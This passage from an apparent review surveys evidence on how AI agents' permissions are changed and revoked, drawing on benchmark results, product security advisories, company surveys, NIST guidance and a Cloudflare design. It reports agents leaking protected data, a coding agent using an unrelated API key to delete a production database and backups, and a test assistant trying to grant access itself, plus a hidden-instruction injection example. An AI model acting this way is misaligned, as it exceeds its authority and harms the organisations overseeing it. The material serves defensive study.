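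*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing withdrawn access. It tests complete agent systems with files, tools and lasting memory in 208 scenarios, each of which includes an attempt to obtain protected information. In 96 of them, someone's membership or role, or the relationship between groups, changes before the test, and the agents receive notice of the change.

| Model, with the OpenClaw agent software | Privacy violations, fixed groups | Privacy violations, after a change | Legitimate tasks completed after a change |
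| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 28.1% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 43.8% | 51.0% | 100% |

The agents finished every legitimate task after a change, but they often also disclosed protected information. Chen and colleagues identify failed revocation and work carried over from an earlier situation as two recurring causes. The figures can't isolate the effect of losing access, because the changes also include people joining groups and gaining roles, and the cases without a change used different scenarios.

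*CoSec* also avoids the A-to-B-to-C problem through its definition of a violation. When two groups merge or begin to cooperate, information that either group already protected doesn't automatically become available to the other. Whether a disclosure is a violation depends on the information's owner and original group under the current rules, much as it would with an origin label.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an experiment to isolate the effect of withdrawing access. It would compare three continuations of one shared project history, in which a collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. After the collaborator loses access, the assistant's next handover to them should leave out the protected information. Once they regain access, they should see the earlier records again, except any erased in the meantime.

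## Reports from deployed products and organisations

Outside the laboratory, evidence about changing agents' permissions comes mainly from security advisories, company surveys and engineering advice. This evidence is less controlled than the experiments, but it covers products that people use and faults that researchers did not plan.

### Faults in the approval systems of three products

A security advisory is a public notice that a product had a fault, usually naming the version that fixes it. As groundwork for commit-time authorisation, Santos-Grueiro reviewed advisories for Cursor (a code editor with an agent), Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and OpenClaw (open-source agent software). Seventeen qualified by naming a fixed version, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside what that permission covered.

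| What happened | Advisories |
| --- | --- |
| The product did something that the approval had never covered | 12 |
| A file, program, folder or setting changed after approval, and the product still acted | 4 |
| The operator tightened the policy, and the product still ran an action already in the queue | 1 |

In the 12 cases, nothing had changed since the approval. The approval screen might have left out part of a command, for instance, or the product might have saved a decision about one action as permission for a wider range. Checking for revocation wouldn't have stopped these actions, because the approvals were still valid. To stop them, the product had to compare the approved action with the one it was about to run.

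Only the last row involves a change to the policy itself. The fix for that fault rechecks the policy when the system delivers the queued action, shortly before the action runs. Santos-Grueiro also mentions a similar fault in Jenkins, a program for building and testing software. The fault let users rerun a build after someone had revoked the approval of its script. Jenkins isn't an agent product, so it doesn't count towards the 17.

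OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17 advisories, possibly because its developers publish more advisories or attract more scrutiny, so the count doesn't show that it is the least safe of the three. The selection rules also left out forged approvals, approvals that agents gave themselves, and actions that ran with no approval at all. Santos-Grueiro excluded four borderline cases, and a language model that applied the same rules to all 21 cases reached the same decision on 18. The total could therefore change by a few, but the faults are real, because each advisory names a version that fixes the fault.

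Each fix checks a single fact. Fourteen check something that every commit-time policy has to check anyway, such as whether the approval covers the exact command. The other three check outside facts, such as the contents of a script, and a company would have to list those facts in its policy.

Santos-Grueiro also inspected how agent frameworks handle approved calls. LangChain matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list. OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms and, like LangChain in the earlier tests, doesn't reread the approval policy or the outside state when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the decision when it runs the call and ties that decision to a fingerprint of the call's arguments. According to its documentation, Claude Code checks a second time where a file path leads when the agent opens the file. Each of these checks protects against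 one kind of mismatch in certain tools. The findings apply to versions from October 2026. Developers can add a fuller check, as the CommitGate experiments did.

### Access that outlasts the task

Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Delinea sells software that controls access for people and agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting gaps in access control.

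According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of the leaders surveyed said their organisation had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some organisations revoked permissions on a schedule, some left credentials active until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools. About 51% checked AI access against policy in real time. Some organisations could revoke a credential immediately but needed longer to end the session using it.

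The 42% figure measures how many companies lack automatic removal of access, not how often access actually remained. Some of these companies may remove access promptly by hand, and automatic removal may still miss a token that an agent passed to another service. The question also covered AI tools in general, so some answers may concern chatbots that only read documents.

Delinea reports a headline figure of 87% for leaders who said an AI tool or agent had gone beyond its intended scope and accessed sensitive data in the past year. But Help Net Security writes that they "reported or suspected" this. According to *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?*, Clubic's French report on the survey, about three quarters of these cases were confirmed, which would be around 65% of all the leaders.

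Clubic also reports that in about half of cases, companies let the agent act with the rights of whoever launched it. Such a company can't reduce the agent's access without also reducing that person's, unless a monitor applies separate rules to the agent. Only 36% of the leaders could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. Without a record of who authorised access, a company that revokes one person's grants can't tell which agents should lose access.

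Clubic also retells an April 2026 incident that Delinea cites. A coding agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment when its credentials failed. It found an API key unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. Narrowing the agent's own permissions would not have disabled that key. In the survey, 55% of organisations took at least a day to notice that an agent had gone beyond its scope.

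A second survey, of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK, is closer to the case of the accounts agent. Delinea (2026) says that a "sizable share" of organisations using AI had separation-of-duty conflicts involving AI, and that a similar group had agents that kept running after the person who deployed them had left. The announcement gives no percentage for either, but reports that only 46% continuously monitored the combined risk of access across applications. An agent could therefore prepare payments in one system and approve them in another without anyone noticing the conflict.

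### Surveys from other organisations

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, has run several surveys, but vendors paid for at least two of them. In one of these, only 21% of 418 IT and security professionals had a formal process for retiring agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Token Security, which sells agent security software, funded that survey and helped write the questions.

Aembit, another access-management company, paid for the second, which had 228 responses. It asked how organisations contain an agent, and respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) gives these results:

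| Way of containing an agent | Organisations |
| --- | --- |
| Disable its identity or revoke its tokens | 49% |
| Shut down the computing environment it runs in | 42% |
| Remove or change access policies in real time | 33% |

This is the closest any of the surveys comes to showing how companies change permissions under pressure. More companies cut off the whole agent than edit its policy. That is a reasonable way to stop a hijacked agent, but it also stops the agent's legitimate work and may not stop jobs the agent has already sent elsewhere. The answers concern emergencies, so they are little evidence of how companies handle routine updates.

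SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, found that 92% of organisations fail to replace the credentials of programs and other non-human users every 90 days. This is the best available figure from outside the access-management business. It covers many credentials that no agent uses, and an old credential isn't necessarily a stale permission, since the work it serves may be continuing. But a forgotten or leaked credential keeps working until somebody replaces or revokes it. The finding makes Delinea's account more plausible but doesn't confirm its 42% figure.

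Survey answers also vary too much to rely on a single percentage. In Delinea's sample, 99.7% of organisations had a formal policy on the data that AI may access. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 31% of respondents had formally adopted a policy on the use of agents. The questions and samples differ, and a general data policy that mentions AI might count in the first survey but not in the second.

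### NIST's advice on agent identities

NIST, the American standards agency, has focused on identifying agents before turning to how their permissions should change. In August 2026, its *Back to the Future* warned that people were giving agents their own passwords and long-lived keys because this was the quickest way to get them working. It recommends treating agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. It also says that access should be short-lived and narrow, and that companies shouldn't rely too much on approval prompts.

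Every kind of permission update is easier when each agent has its own identity. If five agents share one account, revoking a permission from the account affects all five, and the log can't show which of them used it. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that, in the survey Aembit paid for, only 36% of organisations give agents dedicated identities and 43% use shared service accounts, with some doing both.

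Microsoft gives similar advice, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns as AI agents act on users' behalf* (2026). It also warns that agents can accumulate broad permissions as their jobs expand, which is a risk of updating permissions incrementally.

In NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether policies can change dynamically when an agent's circumstances do. Their example is an agent that gains new tools and combines data from several of them. Somebody must then decide how sensitive the combined data are and whether the user may see them. The paper lists Next Generation Access Control, an existing standard that supports policy updates triggered by events, as one of several standards that NIST's project may use. NIST doesn't recommend either incremental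 updates or full regeneration.

The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST followed it in October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the component that decides what an agent may do should be separate from the one that decides what to attempt. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, comments are still being sought, so the principles are guidance in progress and not a standard.

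### Cloudflare's access model for single tasks

A more specific design comes from Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes giving an agent a new credential for each task, which expires no later than the task ends. Someone first writes a template for each type of task. When a task starts, the system calculates the most the agent may do:

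ceiling = template ∩ authority of the person or system that started the task ∩ authority of the agent service

The data owner's rules can further reduce the agent's permissions. During the task, these permissions can only become narrower. If the work requires permissions beyond the task's limit, the company has to authorise a new task.

In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. It has ten minutes, and at first it may also contact the processor's support desk. When the confidential report arrives, the system withholds the report while closing the routes to the processor and the support desk. The agent receives the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. If a ledger contains a hidden instruction to send the account history to the support desk, the agent then has no permitted way to follow it. It can still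 post a status and totals to the finance team, but no free text.

The design also handles data carried over from earlier tasks, which weakened some of the per-task research systems. Before a task gets any tools, the system examines restored memory and other inputs. If it can't classify them, the task starts with restricted permissions or doesn't start.

Silverlock combines the two kinds of change. The system derives permissions afresh for each task, as in full regeneration, but people update the templates incrementally. A review process uses the activity log to suggest removing permissions that successful tasks never use, or adding ones whose absence repeatedly makes legitimate work fail. A policy owner then decides whether to accept each suggestion. Silverlock advises caution in removing permissions, because an unused one may be needed for a rare recovery, and in adding them, because an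 attacker may repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

Approved changes to a template apply only to later tasks, so running tasks keep a dangerous permission until their credentials expire, as with the fresh-task condition in *Agenra*. That is tolerable for a ten-minute task but much less so for one that lasts all day.

Silverlock presents a reference architecture and reports no measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. The architecture also suits Cloudflare's business, since it places controls in the network that the agent's traffic passes through. Silverlock identifies one case it doesn't solve, an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If Alice can see revenue figures and Bob can't, an answer prepared for Alice may leak them to Bob.

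### A test assistant that tried to grant access

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product developer Vivek Vuppala describes an agent that tried to change permissions without being told to. He was testing a company assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to grant the access directly instead of filing a request.

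This is an anecdote, and Vuppala doesn't name the system or the model, or say how many tests the team ran or whether the grant went through. It still shows why a safety analysis should count an agent as an administrator if its credential can change permissions. Nobody had attacked the assistant, so looking for malicious text wouldn't have helped.

Vuppala recommends giving the assistant a connection that can only check access, and having a separate service grant it. That service acts on a recorded approval, after checking that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. Vuppala suggests testing this with the same user and the same urgent request. The application should refuse the assistant's direct attempt and leave the user's permissions unchanged.

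### Comparing incremental updates with full regeneration in practice

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these reports. The advisories don't show how many approvals the three products handled correctly, and the surveys count organisations with at least one problem, not problems per task. The surveys also define a problem differently. In the survey that Token Security funded, 65% of respondents had experienced an incident involving an agent, and none of those respondents said the incident had no material effect on the business. They may have counted only serious incidents, whereas Delinea's 87% includes suspected cases of excessive access.

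The causes are just as uncertain. An agent that reads a confidential file outside its task may be using a stale permission, a role that was always too broad or an employee's account. It may also be following a hidden instruction. When a survey respondent reports that an agent "exceeded its scope", any of these could be the cause, and each needs a different fix.

The published results don't separate companies that edit their policies from those that regenerate them, so they can't show which method fails more often. To find out, companies would have to record each policy change, how they made it, how many calls their agents made afterwards, and which of those calls caused harm or failed when they should have succeeded. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead, because a company is most likely to regenerate a policy that is already disorganised. Regenerated policies might therefore have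 more failures at first, even if regenerating them was the better choice.
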